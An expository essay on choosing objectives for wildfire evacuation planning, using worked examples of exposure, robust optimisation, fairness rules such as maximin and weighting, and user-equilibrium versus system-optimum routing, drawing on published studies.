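Suppose one road carries 1,000 vehicles an hour out of two zones. Zone A has 2,000 vehicles, and the fire reaches it after 2.5 hours. Zone B has 1,000 vehicles, and the fire reaches it after 1.5 hours. Assume for now that the fire traps nobody, so vehicles still in a zone when it arrives are exposed but can still drive out.

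| Order of departure | Clearance time | Average exit time | Out by 1.5 hours | Exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Both together, in proportion to size | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 1,500 | 833 |
| B first | 3 hours | 1.5 hours | 1,500 | 500 |

If zone A goes first, all of zone B is still waiting when the fire reaches it. If both go together, zone B gets a third of the road, so 500 of its vehicles are still inside after 1.5 hours, and 333 of zone A's are still inside after 2.5 hours. If zone B goes first, it is empty after an hour, and zone A has 500 vehicles left when the fire reaches it. No order can strand fewer than 500 vehicles, because only 2,500 can leave in 2.5 hours.

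Clearance time and average exit time, the two most familiar measures, are the same for all three plans. The road is full for three hours whatever the order, so $F(t)$ always rises by 1,000 vehicles an hour. A program that minimised either measure could recommend A first, the worst plan of the three, and correctly report that no faster plan exists.

A more demanding version of these measures doesn't help choose between the three plans in the table, because all of them are *earliest-arrival flows*. Such a flow gets as many people out as possible by every moment, not just by one deadline. *Improved Algorithms for the Evacuation Route Planning Problem* (2016) reports that this approach works better with distant exits and shared bottlenecks than one that minimises total cost.

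Including the fire in the network helps only when the fire would trap someone. If the fire closed only zone B's exit, after 1.5 hours, evacuating A first would get 2,000 vehicles out, evacuating both zones together would get 2,500 out, and evacuating B first would get all 3,000 out. A maximum-flow program would therefore reject evacuating A first. But in the first plans that Borgwardt and colleagues computed for their three test areas, everyone escaped, so the program was minimising only clearance time.

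### What each measure misses

If one ranch is three hours from safety even on empty roads, every plan has a clearance time of at least three hours. Getting everyone else out sooner doesn't reduce that figure, so a program that minimises only clearance time may delay them needlessly. A reviewer could check for this by looking for households that must wait under the plan even though the road has room for them.

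A low average exit time can hide very long waits for a small group. If a car from a remote canyon takes up as much road space as three cars from near the exit, a program can lower the average by sending the canyon's residents last, even if they wait for hours. A reviewer should therefore also ask for the latest exit time in each zone.

With a single deadline, a person who gets out a minute late counts the same as one who never gets out. If a program cannot empty a zone in time, it may give the road to other zones and schedule the remaining departures arbitrarily, or not at all.

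The number exposed is the best of the four measures for a fast-moving fire, but it leaves out deaths on the journey and ignores the safety margin. In the example, officials could send zone A for half an hour, then all of zone B, then the rest of zone A. That plan also leaves 500 vehicles exposed, but zone B's last car leaves just as the fire arrives. One remedy is to count the vehicles still inside 15 minutes before the fire is due. By that count, sending zone B first scores 750, while the plan that interrupts zone A scores 1,000. A program could also use average exit time to choose between plans that still tie.

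When the clock starts also matters. For the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* (2026) measures delay as the number of people departing multiplied by the time since the evacuation order. That is a fair measure of how residents responded to the order, but it would be a poor objective for officials because a late order could improve the score. If the order came an hour late, people who had already fled would add nothing to the delay. Starting the clock at the first report of the fire would remove this problem.

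### A bus planner with a deadline

In *GREAT-EER*, Lischka and Kulcsár (2026) test a program that maximises the number of people evacuated by a deadline. It plans routes for buses that start at one safe site, collect people, return to unload and go out again. Every bus must be back by the deadline. The tests used real roads in San Francisco and 100 pick-up points, each with one to five people. Some people would stop waiting for a bus before the deadline.

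GREAT-EER is a neural network that learned by trial and error on 25,000 invented evacuations, with the number of people collected as its reward. After about eight hours of training, it could plan a new evacuation almost instantly. One test with three 50-seat buses and 90 minutes produced the following results.

| Method | People collected | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule: go where there are most people per minute of driving | 85.5% | 0.003 seconds |
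| GREAT-EER | 94.4% | 1 second |
| Exact solver | 88.2% | 24 hours |
| Exact solver, starting from GREAT-EER's plan | 95.1% | 10 minutes |

An exact solver would find the best plan given enough time, but a day was not enough here. On small problems with 20 pick-up points, where the solver works well, GREAT-EER came within about two percentage points of it. It also matched or beat the simple rule at every setting the researchers tried. So the method is good at maximising its objective, and any doubts should be about the objective.

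With one 50-seat bus and half an hour, the plans collected about 31 percent of the people. Those close to the safe site were more likely to be collected. Driving to a distant stop takes time the bus could use to collect several groups nearby, so a program that scores one point per person tends to skip it.

Lischka and Kulcsár assume that everyone the buses don't pick up will drive. That fits their aim of taking cars off the road, but their model doesn't simulate the resulting traffic. The assumption is false for residents without cars, and 69 percent of them would still be at home in the half-hour test. The program could give some people more weight, and the researchers mention children and vulnerable residents, but the tests weighted everyone equally. The tests also assumed that boarding takes no time, which makes any plan that includes wheelchair users look faster than it would be.

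An agency that used such a planner for residents without cars should ask for a list of the people no bus will reach and check whether the same people are on it in every scenario.

### The average or the slowest group

Moyalan, de Castro and colleagues (2026) compared objectives directly in *Equivalent Circuit Model-based Electric Vehicle Evacuation with Mobile Charging Stations*. They planned routes, charging stops and the positions of mobile chargers for electric cars with little charge left, using the Californian city of Anaheim and Mariposa, a small rural town in the same state, as test areas. They divided the cars into eight groups in Anaheim and seven in Mariposa, and each group travelled together from one origin to one destination.

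The program minimised the average evacuation time across groups, the slowest group's time, or a combination of the average and the largest deviation from it. Moyalan and colleagues call the slowest group's time the "worst case", a term that does not refer to the severity of the fire.

In Anaheim, the slowest group took equally long under all three objectives because the road network set the limit. In Mariposa, minimising the average served the slowest group as well as minimising that group's time directly. Minimising the average also made the average about 5 percent lower in each place, at the starting ranges for which the researchers report the difference. On these two networks, targeting the slowest group instead of the average did not help that group and slightly delayed the others. The result could easily differ on a network where groups compete for the same bottleneck.

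Penalising deviation from the average slowed evacuation much more. In Mariposa, with cars that started with 40 kilometres of range, the average evacuation time was about three times as long as when the program minimised the average alone. The groups' times were closer together, but even the slowest group took longer. The size of the slowdown depends on how much weight the designers give to deviation.

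Moyalan and colleagues also ran the Mariposa routes through a detailed traffic simulation with signals, stop signs and slow turns. All seven groups took longer than the optimiser had predicted. Its predictions were 3 to 22 percent below the simulated times, and one group predicted to take 44 minutes took 56. For five of the seven groups, the error was larger than the 5 percent difference between objectives. The errors may affect rival plans equally and leave their ranking unchanged, but an agency would have to simulate both plans to know.

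Charger positions mattered more than whether the plan optimised for the average or the slowest group. The optimised positions cut simulated evacuation times by 36 to 44 percent for four of the seven groups, compared with a simple rule that sent chargers to the nearest available site.

### Reversing lanes and staggering departures

When every route out passes through one bottleneck, clearance time can't be less than the number of vehicles divided by the bottleneck's capacity. Officials can then shorten the evacuation only by adding capacity or reducing the number of vehicles. *Macroscopic Traffic Flow Network Modeling For Wildfire Evacuation* (2026) identifies such a limit in Lahaina, Hawaii, where a wildfire killed 102 people in 2023 and the only way out was a two-lane highway.

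Lane reversal, or *contraflow*, adds capacity by using inbound lanes for outbound traffic. In the two-zone example, if contraflow doubled the road's capacity from the start, everyone would be out after 1.5 hours and nobody would be exposed, whatever the order of departure.

But reversing a lane takes time, because police have to close every entrance and turn back inbound traffic. If this took an hour, the clearance time would be two hours whatever the order of evacuation. Evacuating zone B first would leave nobody exposed, while evacuating zone A first would still leave all 1,000 of zone B's vehicles exposed. A planner who looked only at clearance time would see a one-hour improvement in both cases. Ambulances and buses on their way in could also no longer use the reversed lane, so the network should include those trips.

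Staggered orders keep the number of vehicles on a road below the point at which it jams. In the two-zone example, a crowded road still carries 1,000 vehicles an hour, but jammed roads carry fewer. If simultaneous departure cut the flow to 800 an hour, the clearance time would rise to 3.75 hours and 1,267 vehicles would be exposed, which would be worse than sending A first.

Researchers have tried many ways of setting the stages. Borgwardt and colleagues' review includes models that minimise total evacuation time, delay some areas' announcements to reduce waiting on the road, or optimise how much warning each stage gets. *Recent Advances in Disaster Emergency Response Planning* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes work that evacuates whole zones together to make instructions less confusing. One version forbids interrupting a zone's evacuation once it has begun. This would rule out sending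 half of zone A's early departures, stopping them for zone B and starting again, a plan that would be very hard to explain to residents.

An optimiser may stagger departures even if nobody has specified this. In the network that Borgwardt and colleagues use, vehicles can wait at their starting point or their destination but not in between. The program therefore keeps people at home until the road has room for them. The clearance time it calculates is right only if people wait as planned and then take their assigned roads. A commander should check whether the plan depends on departure times that the alerts won't announce.

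### When the forecast may be wrong

The number of people exposed depends on when the fire arrives, which nobody knows exactly. Suppose the wind in the two-zone example might shift, so that the fire reaches zone A after one hour but does not reach zone B for at least three hours.

| Order of departure | Exposed if the forecast holds | Exposed if the wind shifts | Average with a 10% chance of a shift |
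|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Both together | 833 | 1,333 | 883 |
| B first | 500 | 2,000 | 650 |

*Stochastic optimisation* usually looks for the best average outcome, and *robust optimisation* for the best worst case:

$$\min_x \sum_s p_s E_s(x) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_x \max_s E_s(x)$$

where $s$ is a possible course of the fire, $p_s$ is its probability, and $E_s(x)$ is the number exposed under plan $x$ if it happens. The best average comes from sending B first. The best worst case comes from sending A first, which guarantees that no more than 1,000 vehicles are exposed but raises the average by 350. The two rules would agree on A first if the chance of a shift were above one third.

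The main argument for the average is that it takes account of how likely each outcome is. But it needs probabilities that forecasters may not be able to supply in the first hour of a fire. Minimising the worst case avoids that problem, but the answer depends heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. If someone added a fire that reached both zones after ten minutes, about 2,833 vehicles would be exposed whatever the evacuation order. All three plans would have the same worst case, so the rule would no longer favour any of them.

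A planner could instead minimise the largest *regret*, which is the difference between a plan's result and the best possible result in the same scenario. The largest regret is 500 vehicles for A first, 333 for both together and 1,000 for B first, so a planner using this rule would send both together. Including the hopeless ten-minute fire would not change that choice, because every plan has zero regret in that scenario. A planner could also use a *chance constraint*, which requires a plan to work with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Pu and colleagues report that Lim and colleagues used one to find the shortest clearance time when the number of evacuees was uncertain.

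None of these rules is correct in every case. When a mistake could kill hundreds of people, it is reasonable to give up some average performance for protection against a bad outcome. Someone has to decide how much, and that decision should not be hidden in a solver's settings.

#### Plans that can change

Officials can use *two-stage* planning, making some decisions at the start and leaving others, including parts of the sequence, until they know more. *A Relaxation-Based Decomposition Approach for Solving a Supported-Evacuation Problem in Wildfires* (2026) applies this approach to patients who wait at assembly areas for transport, each with a strict time limit. Its model combines the choice of facility locations with vehicle routes under several kinds of uncertainty. Pu and colleagues describe a similar model for hospitals in a hurricane's path, which revises the order in which patients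 leave as the storm develops.

A plan that officials can change partway through can do much better than a fixed one. Suppose officials in the two-zone example start by evacuating zone A and will know after half an hour whether the wind has shifted. If it has, they continue with zone A, and 1,000 vehicles are exposed. If it hasn't, they switch to zone B, finish it just in time and then return to zone A, and 500 vehicles are exposed. Each result is the best possible in its scenario, and none of the three fixed plans achieves both.

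But this plan leaves no room for delay. If the forecast holds, every six minutes of delay in switching to zone B leaves another 100 vehicles exposed there. Before approving such a plan, a commander would need to know how quickly forecasters can confirm the wind, how quickly a new alert can go out, and whether police can keep zone A's residents at home.

Lischka and Kulcsár tested a smaller version of this problem in 100 simulated evacuations, each with one bus and a one-hour limit. Travel times usually stayed within 10 percent of the forecast, and a fifth of the stops had nobody waiting. They compared two kinds of fixed plan, one optimised more heavily than the other, with a version of GREAT-EER that chose each stop during the trip. The more heavily optimised plans broke the time limit in 15 runs and the others in nine, while the adaptive version never broke it. The share of people the adaptive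 version collected was between the shares for the two kinds of fixed plan, counting only the runs where the fixed plans met the limit.

Lischka and Kulcsár suspect that the more heavily optimised plans failed more often because they had used up the spare time. A fixed plan with a ten-minute reserve might also have stayed within the limit, without a neural network. Even in the mild Mariposa test, with the road open and no fire in the simulation, the optimiser's travel times were off by up to 22 percent.

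## Putting fairness into the objective

The number exposed is a total, so two plans with the same total can put different people in danger. In the example of two zones on one road, sending zone B first leaves 500 vehicles exposed, all of them in zone A. Officials could instead let out 833 of B's vehicles and 667 of A's during the first hour and a half, and only A's after that. When the fire reached each zone, 167 vehicles would still be in B and 333 in A, which is the same total of 500 but one sixth of each zone's vehicles.

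This equality would not increase the number of exposed vehicles, but the average exposed vehicle would spend 35 minutes in a burning zone, compared with 15 minutes if B went first. B's last 167 vehicles would wait at least an hour after the fire arrived, because A's vehicles would be using the road. Officials therefore have to decide what to share equally before they can say which plan is fairer.

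### What to share, and between whom

They could share out warning time, exit time, the risk of death, or help such as bus seats. An equal share of one can mean a very unequal share of another. If both zones leave together in proportion to their size, every vehicle has the same chance of an early place on the road, but half of zone B is exposed to the fire, compared with only a sixth of zone A, because the fire reaches B sooner. An hour's warning is enough for a family with a car but far too little for someone waiting for a wheelchair van. Equal access to the road is little use to people whose evacuation order comes hours late, as it did in west Altadena in January 2025.

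In *Assessing Group Fairness with Social Welfare Optimization*, Chen, Hooker and Leben (2024) make a similar point about statistical parity, which compares the rates at which a program selects people from different groups. Comparing rates ignores how much selection or rejection affects each person's welfare, and a rejection may do more harm to someone who is already disadvantaged. The common kinds of parity can also conflict. Suppose a program gives bus seats only to people who need them. Demographic parity requires the same share of every group to get a seat, while equalised odds requires the same share of the people *in need* in every group to get one. If the share of people in need differs between groups, the program can't do both.

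The risk of death is the best candidate for measuring fairness between groups, since warnings, roads and buses matter mainly because they reduce it. Where planners can't estimate that risk, the share of each group exposed to the hazard is a reasonable substitute.

The groups could be zones, income or racial groups, or people with and without access and functional needs. Zones are convenient because officials already issue orders by zone, but one zone can contain a gated estate and a trailer park. *Equity in Stochastic Healthcare Facility Location* (2021) distinguishes sharing between similar parties from sharing between parties with different needs. Equal shares of transport make sense for two similar suburbs, but not for a suburb and a retirement village. Anti-discrimination law also affects which groups an agency has to compare.

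### Four rules

Let $N_i$ be the number of people in group $i$, $E_i(x)$ the number of them exposed under plan $x$, and $e_i(x) = E_i(x)/N_i$ the share exposed.

**Equal shares.** The program minimises the total exposed, but only among plans that expose the same share of every group:

$$\min_x \sum_i E_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_i(x) = e_j(x) \text{ for all } i, j$$

Under this rule nobody faces more danger because of the group they belong to, and anyone can check the result afterwards. Exact equality is often impossible, so designers may instead penalise inequality, for instance with the Gini coefficient:

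$$G = \frac{\sum_{i<j} |u_i - u_j|}{n \sum_i u_i}$$

where $u_i$ is the share of group $i$ that gets out and $n$ is the number of groups. Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, object that equality is not the same thing as fairness, because it gives no priority to people who are badly off. A plan that gets 10 percent of every zone out has a Gini coefficient of zero, and so does a plan that gets 90 percent out.

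**Best outcome for the worst off.** The program makes the largest exposed share as small as possible:

$$\min_x \max_i \, e_i(x)$$

The defence comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would accept if they didn't know their own place in society. As Chen and Hooker summarise it, no rational person would accept being the least advantaged unless she would have been even worse off under any other policy. Rawls meant this argument for the design of social institutions, and applying it to the order in which zones leave is a stretch. A resident who didn't know her zone, and cared only about surviving, might choose the plan with the fewest people exposed. The economist John Harsanyi used much the same thought experiment to argue for the policy with the best average outcome.

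The formula also ignores every group except the worst off. A *lexicographic* version can fix this by doing the best it can for the worst-off group, then for the next worst without harming the first, and so on. Pu and colleagues include an evacuation model of this type in their review. *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (2022) applies a simpler form of the idea to teams that inspect damage after a disaster. Its program maximises the lowest coverage of any community group and uses total travel time to break ties.

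A planner can adopt the worst-off rule by accident. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness* (2022) shows that the rule's objective equals the average outcome plus the gap between the average and the worst. A planner who adds that gap to the average as a "fairness penalty" with a weight of one is therefore optimising only for the worst-off group.

**Extra weight.** The program minimises $\sum_i w_i \, E_i(x)$, as in the simple optimiser, but with a higher weight $w_i$ for some groups. This gives those groups priority, up to a limit set by the weights. If a person in zone B has a weight of 3 and a person in zone A a weight of 1, the program will expose up to three people in A to protect one in B. Weights are much harder to interpret when the quantities have different units. Few officials could say how many missing blankets are as bad as an extra hour of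 driving. Kim, Bodur and colleagues (2026), in *Evacuation Planning for Disaster Preparedness*, minimise a weighted sum of evacuation time and unmet demand for relief supplies, and found the results "highly sensitive" to the emphasis on each.

**A guaranteed minimum.** The program minimises the total exposed, but no group may have more than a share $c$ exposed:

$$\min_x \sum_i E_i(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad e_i(x) \le c \text{ for all } i$$

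An official can explain this rule to a public meeting in one sentence. But the limit is somewhat arbitrary, a group just inside it gets no further help, and if the limit is too strict, no plan will satisfy it.

*Operational Research* (2023) describes two softer threshold rules. One favours the worst off until everyone else loses too much, and the other maximises total benefit until inequality becomes too great. Chen and Hooker set their threshold in the same units as the outcome. For exit times, a planner might choose 20 minutes, and groups within 20 minutes of the slowest would then get priority. Their program took at most 18 seconds for each threshold they tried on health care and shelter planning problems.

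### When equality leaves more people exposed

Suppose nobody in the two zones has a car. Zone A has 2,000 people who each need one transport slot, such as a bus seat. Zone B has 1,000 people who each need two, because they use wheelchairs or travel with equipment. Only 2,500 slots are available before the fire arrives.

| Rule | Exposed in A | Exposed in B | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest people exposed | 0 | 750 (75%) | 750 |
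| At most half of either zone exposed | 500 (25%) | 500 (50%) | 1,000 |
| Equal shares, or best outcome for the worst-off zone | 750 (37.5%) | 375 (37.5%) | 1,125 |
| Extra weight on B, above 2 | 1,500 (75%) | 0 | 1,500 |

Moving one person from B uses slots that would have moved two people from A. Compared with the plan that leaves the fewest people exposed, equal shares therefore protect 375 more people in B but expose 750 more in A. Economists call the relative loss the *price of fairness*. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2023) defines it by comparing a fair solution with the one that has the highest total benefit. Here the number of people who get out falls from 2,250 to 1,875, so the price of fairness is one sixth.

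How many fewer people get out under equal shares depends on how different the groups are. If B's people needed ten slots each, equal shares would get 625 people out instead of 2,050, about 70 percent fewer. *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that the loss may approach 100 percent in the worst case as the number of parties grows, but may be small when the parties are similar. In the road example, every vehicle took up the same amount of road, so equality did not increase the total number of people exposed.

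Extra weight behaves very differently from the other rules. If a person in B counts less than twice as much as a person in A, the program moves all of A first and leaves 750 people in B. If the weight is above 2, it moves all of B first and leaves 1,500 people in A. An official who raised the weight from 1.9 to 2.1 to show slightly more concern for disabled residents would double the number of people exposed and shift all of the danger from B to A. At exactly 2, every plan that fills the slots scores the same. Before approving a weighted plan, a reviewer should rerun the program with slightly higher and lower weights.

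*Alpha fairness* avoids the sudden switch. A further gain for a group counts for less as that group becomes better off. If everyone within a zone has the same chance of a slot, and $u_A$ and $u_B$ are those chances, the program maximises

$$2000\,f(u_A) + 1000\,f(u_B), \qquad f(u) = \frac{u^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

with $f(u) = \log u$ when $\alpha = 1$. The 2,500 slots mean that $u_A + u_B$ can be at most 1.25. With $\alpha$ at 1, a small gain counts double for a person with half the chance of getting out, and with $\alpha$ at 2 it counts four times as much.

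| $\alpha$ | Exposed in A | Exposed in B | Total exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 750 | 750 |
| 1 | 333 | 583 | 917 |
| 2 | 536 | 482 | 1,018 |
| Very large | 750 | 375 | 1,125 |

The plan now changes gradually, and B never ends up better protected than A, however high $\alpha$ is. But as Chen and Hooker point out, $\alpha$ has no obvious meaning outside the formula. Hardly anyone can argue about whether it should be 1 or 2 in the way a resident can argue about whether half of a zone is too many people to leave exposed.

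Strict equality does worst when a shortage affects only one group. Suppose the accessible vans can carry only 250 of B's people. To keep the shares equal, the program would have to leave 75 percent of A behind as well. That would expose 2,250 people in total while 1,500 slots went unused. The lexicographic rule would fill those slots, because moving more people from A would not harm B.

For most agencies, the best starting point is probably to minimise the number of people exposed, subject to a guaranteed minimum level of protection. Officials can publish that minimum along with how many people it protects and how many it exposes. In this example, every ten-point cut in B's exposed share protects 100 people in B and exposes 200 more in A. Some residents will object to that trade-off, but they will know what it is.

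### A bus planner with a penalty for inequity

Tang, Wang and Delle Monache (2024), in *Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations*, trained a program to send buses to disaster zones in the San Francisco Bay Area. The simulation used a road network with 228,160 nodes, positions from the timetables of 22 bus agencies, and historical data on wildfires, landslides, floods and earthquakes. The program learned by trial and error to minimise

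$$T + |r| \times T$$

where $T$ is the total time that evacuees spend waiting and travelling. The correlation $r$ relates the number of people waiting in each zone to whether the regional transport commission labels the zone an "equity priority community". If labelled zones have more people waiting than the others, $r$ is positive.

| Method | Total time, thousands of minutes | Size of the correlation |
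|---|---|---|
| Planner with the inequity penalty | 1,395 | 0.102 |
| Same planner without the penalty | 1,281 | 0.189 |
| Go to the quickest zone to reach | 1,496 | 0.191 |
| Go to the place with most people waiting | 1,712 | 0.169 |
| Choose affected places and shelters at random | 6,437 | 0.156 |

The penalty nearly halved the correlation and added about 9 percent to the total time. It also seems to have shortened the longest waits. Some evacuees waited up to 100 minutes without it, but only a few waited more than 50 with it. The trade-off looks worthwhile, but the waiting times cover all evacuees together, so they don't show whether the shorter waits went to people in the priority communities.

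The correlation is a poor measure of fairness. It is zero whenever labelled and unlabelled zones have the same average number of people waiting, whether that number is five or five thousand. Sending buses at random took five times as long as using the planner without the penalty, yet scored as more equitable. The formula also uses the absolute value of $r$, so the penalty is the same whether the priority communities are cleared first or last. Despite the name, the program promotes equality between the two kinds of zone and gives neither priority.

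It is also unclear whether training with the penalty lowered the combined score. Using the averages in the table, $T + |r| \times T$ is about 1,537 for the planner with the penalty and 1,523 for the planner without it. By this estimate, the planner trained to minimise the combined score did slightly worse on it. The true scores may differ, because the simulation calculates the penalty as the evacuation proceeds and a product of averages is only a rough guide.

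### Exits reserved for slower people

Zhang, Zhao and Elmalaki (2024), in *Towards Fairness-aware Crowd Management System and Surge Prevention in Smart Cities*, tested a simpler intervention. They simulated 1,363 people leaving an event with an exit in each corner. A quarter of the crowd, 340 people, moved at half the normal speed. In one version, everyone went to the nearest exit. In another, all the slower people had to use one exit reserved for them. They measured unfairness as the difference between the two groups' average exit times, divided by the average for everyone.

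The table gives average exit times, converted here from simulation steps into seconds.

| Where the crowd started | Slower people, nearest exit | Slower people, reserved exit | Others, nearest exit | Others, reserved exit | Unfairness, nearest to reserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around a central stage | 60 | 74 | 33 | 35 | 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Around an off-centre stage | 63 | 47 | 34 | 40 | 0.71 to 0.16 |
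| Spread evenly | 31 | 66 | 16 | 16 | 0.75 to 1.76 |
| Mostly in one corner | 38 | 44 | 20 | 28 | 0.73 to 0.49 |

The reserved exit was an improvement when the stage was off-centre. The slower people got out 16 seconds sooner, the others got out six seconds later, and the average for the whole crowd barely changed. But when the crowd was spread evenly, many slower people had to cross the site to reach their exit, and their average time more than doubled.

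When an objective includes the gap between groups, a plan can score better while making both groups slower. This happened with the crowd in one corner, where the unfairness score fell by a third only because the faster people lost more time than the slower ones. Zhang and colleagues say their measure aligns with Rawls's principles, but following his rule here would have meant using the nearest exits, since the slower group left sooner that way. They also claim in the text that fairness improved by about 80 percent for this crowd, but the figures in their table give 33 to 40 percent.

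Zhang and colleagues put children, older people and disabled people into one group and gave them all the same speed. An average for such a mixed group can hide large differences within it. Suppose that in the transport example half of B's residents need one slot and the other half need three. The average is still two. A program that must leave equal shares of each zone exposed, and otherwise minimises the total exposed, would now get 70 percent of each zone out. But in B it would take all 500 people who need one slot and only 200 of the 500 who need three. The two zones would have equal evacuation rates, but 60 percent of the people in B who need three slots would still be there when the fire arrived. To prevent this, designers would have to apply the limit to those people as a separate group.

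An agency can remove some unfairness without making anyone worse off. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (2026) reports that people acted on a system's alerts at a rate of 78 percent overall, but 63 percent among elderly people and 66 percent among recent migrants. After two adjustments for fairness, the rates were 80 percent overall, 75 percent among elderly people and 77 percent among recent migrants. In interviews, people mentioned unfamiliar terms and difficulty finding shelters. An agency can fix problems like those without giving anyone less access to transport.

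### People missing from the data

A fair formula can still produce an unfair plan if the program lacks data on who needs help. Suppose two zones, C and D, each have 200 residents without a car. The county's register lists 180 of them in C but 60 in D, and there are 120 bus seats. A program that gives equal shares to the people on the register will send 90 seats to C and 30 to D, half the listed number in each. Those seats are enough for 45 percent of the residents without a car in C but 15 percent in D. An audit that used the same register would not detect this inequality.

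The people missing from such a list are unlikely to be a random sample. Some don't know the register exists, don't speak the language of the form, or don't want the government to know where they live. Whether a household has a car also depends on the time of day. If someone has driven the only car to work, the grandparents and children at home will need a lift.

The research models represent these residents crudely. Lischka and Kulcsár made pick-up points more likely where taxi trips had started or ended, using about 25,000 trips as a stand-in for population density. This does little harm in a test of computing methods, but in a real plan it would favour areas where people can afford taxis, and a bus evacuation is mainly for residents who can't. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026), which tests fairness in the routing of driverless taxis, warns that taxi records may reflect past bias in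 the service and notes that its own measures compare trips and places, not demographic groups.

Tang and colleagues divided the whole population of each affected census tract evenly among the tract's nodes. Their program therefore sends buses to households with two cars, and it can't distinguish a tower block for older residents from a street of family houses.

Better data can make a plan less fair if the objective stays the same. Lischka and Kulcsár gave every person one seat in their tests, though they note that some people need more space. If an agency corrected this and counted two seats for a wheelchair user, but still scored one point per person, the program would be more likely to leave wheelchair users behind, because each would take two seats for one point. If the agency didn't correct the figure, the bus might arrive without room for the chair. The agency has to correct the space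 and also add a guarantee or a weight. This would be easy because the program already has separate numbers for the space a person takes and the reward for collecting them.

Planners often fill gaps with an index. The best known in the United States is the Social Vulnerability Index from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which covers household composition, disability and access to transport. *Evacuation destination choices during Hurricane Ian* (2026) uses it but notes that it describes whole census tracts and was not designed specifically for modelling evacuations. The index can help an agency decide which neighbourhoods to visit first, but it can't identify which households there need help.

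Training a model on past decisions causes a different problem, because the model learns to repeat them. In Bangladesh, flood aid has systematically underserved the rural Haor wetlands, and standard models trained on past allocations continue the bias towards cities, according to *FairHealth* (2026). *FairHealth* instead trains a model to learn patterns that don't depend on the district. In a test on 87 sub-districts, this cut the gap between regions by 43 percent, while the share of variation the model explained fell only from 81.1 to 78.4 percent. *Toward Equitable Recovery* (2025), which presents the same work, reports that 70.6 percent of the sub-districts changed rank. This shows how strongly the old pattern had shaped the ranking, but not that the new ranking is better. An evacuation model trained on where buses went in earlier fires could have the same fault.

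Even good data won't help if there are too few vehicles. Pu and colleagues describe one model that schedules round trips by bus for people without cars and another that recruits volunteer drivers. *Ridesharing Evacuation Model of Disaster Response* (Meng and Dong, 2021) plans for drivers to collect others on their way out. Spare car seats rarely suit people who need a wheelchair lift or a stretcher, but those people can still benefit from the transport that others free up. In the transport example, if 500 of A's residents left in neighbours' cars, the slots they gave up would move 250 more people from B. The total exposed would fall from 750 to 500, and nobody would be worse off.

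Before a fire, an agency can test how much the gaps in its register affect the plan. It can compare the register with census estimates of households without a vehicle, add invented residents where the register looks least complete, and run the program again. If adding 50 people to one zone changes which zone gets the buses, the agency should send someone to knock on doors in that zone before it spends more time on the formula.

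## Assigning routes when drivers can choose

People who leave in their own cars don't need transport from the agency, but they compete for road space. Officials can recommend a route to each driver, but they usually can't make anyone take it. The route that is best for traffic overall may be slower for a driver than the one she would choose. A planner therefore has to decide how long a detour to ask her to take and how much to tell her about it.

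### Two roads out of town

Suppose 4,000 vehicles leave a town at the same time, each by either a short road or a long one. The short road takes $10 + x/100$ minutes when $x$ vehicles use it. The long road takes 45 minutes however many vehicles use it.

If drivers know the travel times and choose for themselves, 3,500 take the short road. Both roads then take 45 minutes, so nobody can gain by switching. This is the user equilibrium. At the system optimum, only 1,750 drivers take the short road. Their trip takes 27.5 minutes, the others still take 45, and the average falls to 37.3.

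The two patterns differ because drivers ignore the delay they cause. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025) describes congestion as an externality, a burden that one person's decision places on people who had no say in it. One more car on the short road adds a hundredth of a minute to the trip of every car there. With 3,500 cars on the road, a driver who joins them spends 45 minutes on her own trip and adds a total of 35 minutes to other people's. The long road would also take her 45 minutes, but she would delay no one else.

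Nobody in this example has a longer trip at the system optimum than at equilibrium, because the long road never slows down. This is not true in general. Suppose the long road took 40 minutes plus one more for every 100 vehicles on it. At equilibrium, 3,500 vehicles would still take the short road and everyone would still need 45 minutes. At the system optimum, the average would fall to 42.2 minutes, but 1,250 vehicles would take the long road and need 52.5 minutes, which is 7.5 minutes more than if all drivers had chosen their own routes.

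The plan with the lowest average trip time, the system optimum, isn't necessarily the safest. If fire cut both roads in the original example 40 minutes after departure, no vehicles would escape at equilibrium and 1,750 would escape at the system optimum. Sending 3,000 vehicles down the short road would get all 3,000 out just in time, though the average trip would be longer than at the system optimum.

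### How much drivers' own choices can cost

The *price of anarchy* is the total travel time at user equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. In the original example it is about 1.21. *Bridging the user equilibrium and the system optimum in static traffic assignment* (Morandi, 2021) illustrates the ratio with an example from the economist Arthur Pigou. One road always takes an hour, and the other takes an hour multiplied by the share of drivers who use it. At user equilibrium, everyone takes the second road and needs an hour. An even split would lower the average to three quarters of an hour, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

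That is also the highest possible value on any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic. Boyles and colleagues give a short proof. Let road $a$ take $t_a(z) = c_a + b_a z$ minutes when $z$ vehicles use it, with neither $c_a$ nor $b_a$ negative. Let $x_a$ be its traffic at equilibrium and $y_a$ its traffic at the system optimum. Every driver at equilibrium is already on a fastest route, so if travel times stayed fixed, rearranging the traffic could not save any time:

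$$\sum_a x_a t_a(x_a) \;\le\; \sum_a y_a t_a(x_a) \;=\; \sum_a y_a t_a(y_a) + \sum_a b_a\, y_a (x_a - y_a)$$

Since $y_a(x_a - y_a)$ is at most $x_a^2/4$, the last sum is at most a quarter of the total on the left. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total, so it is at most 4/3 of the optimal total.

Travel times on crowded roads usually rise more steeply than that. The limit is about 1.6 if they rise with the square of traffic and 1.9 if they rise with the cube. There is no limit if travel times grow without bound as a road fills up. Boyles and colleagues, citing studies of Istanbul and Chicago, say the difference between the two totals is typically a few percent in practice. A town with two exits and a fire behind it may be quite different from a large city with many alternative routes.

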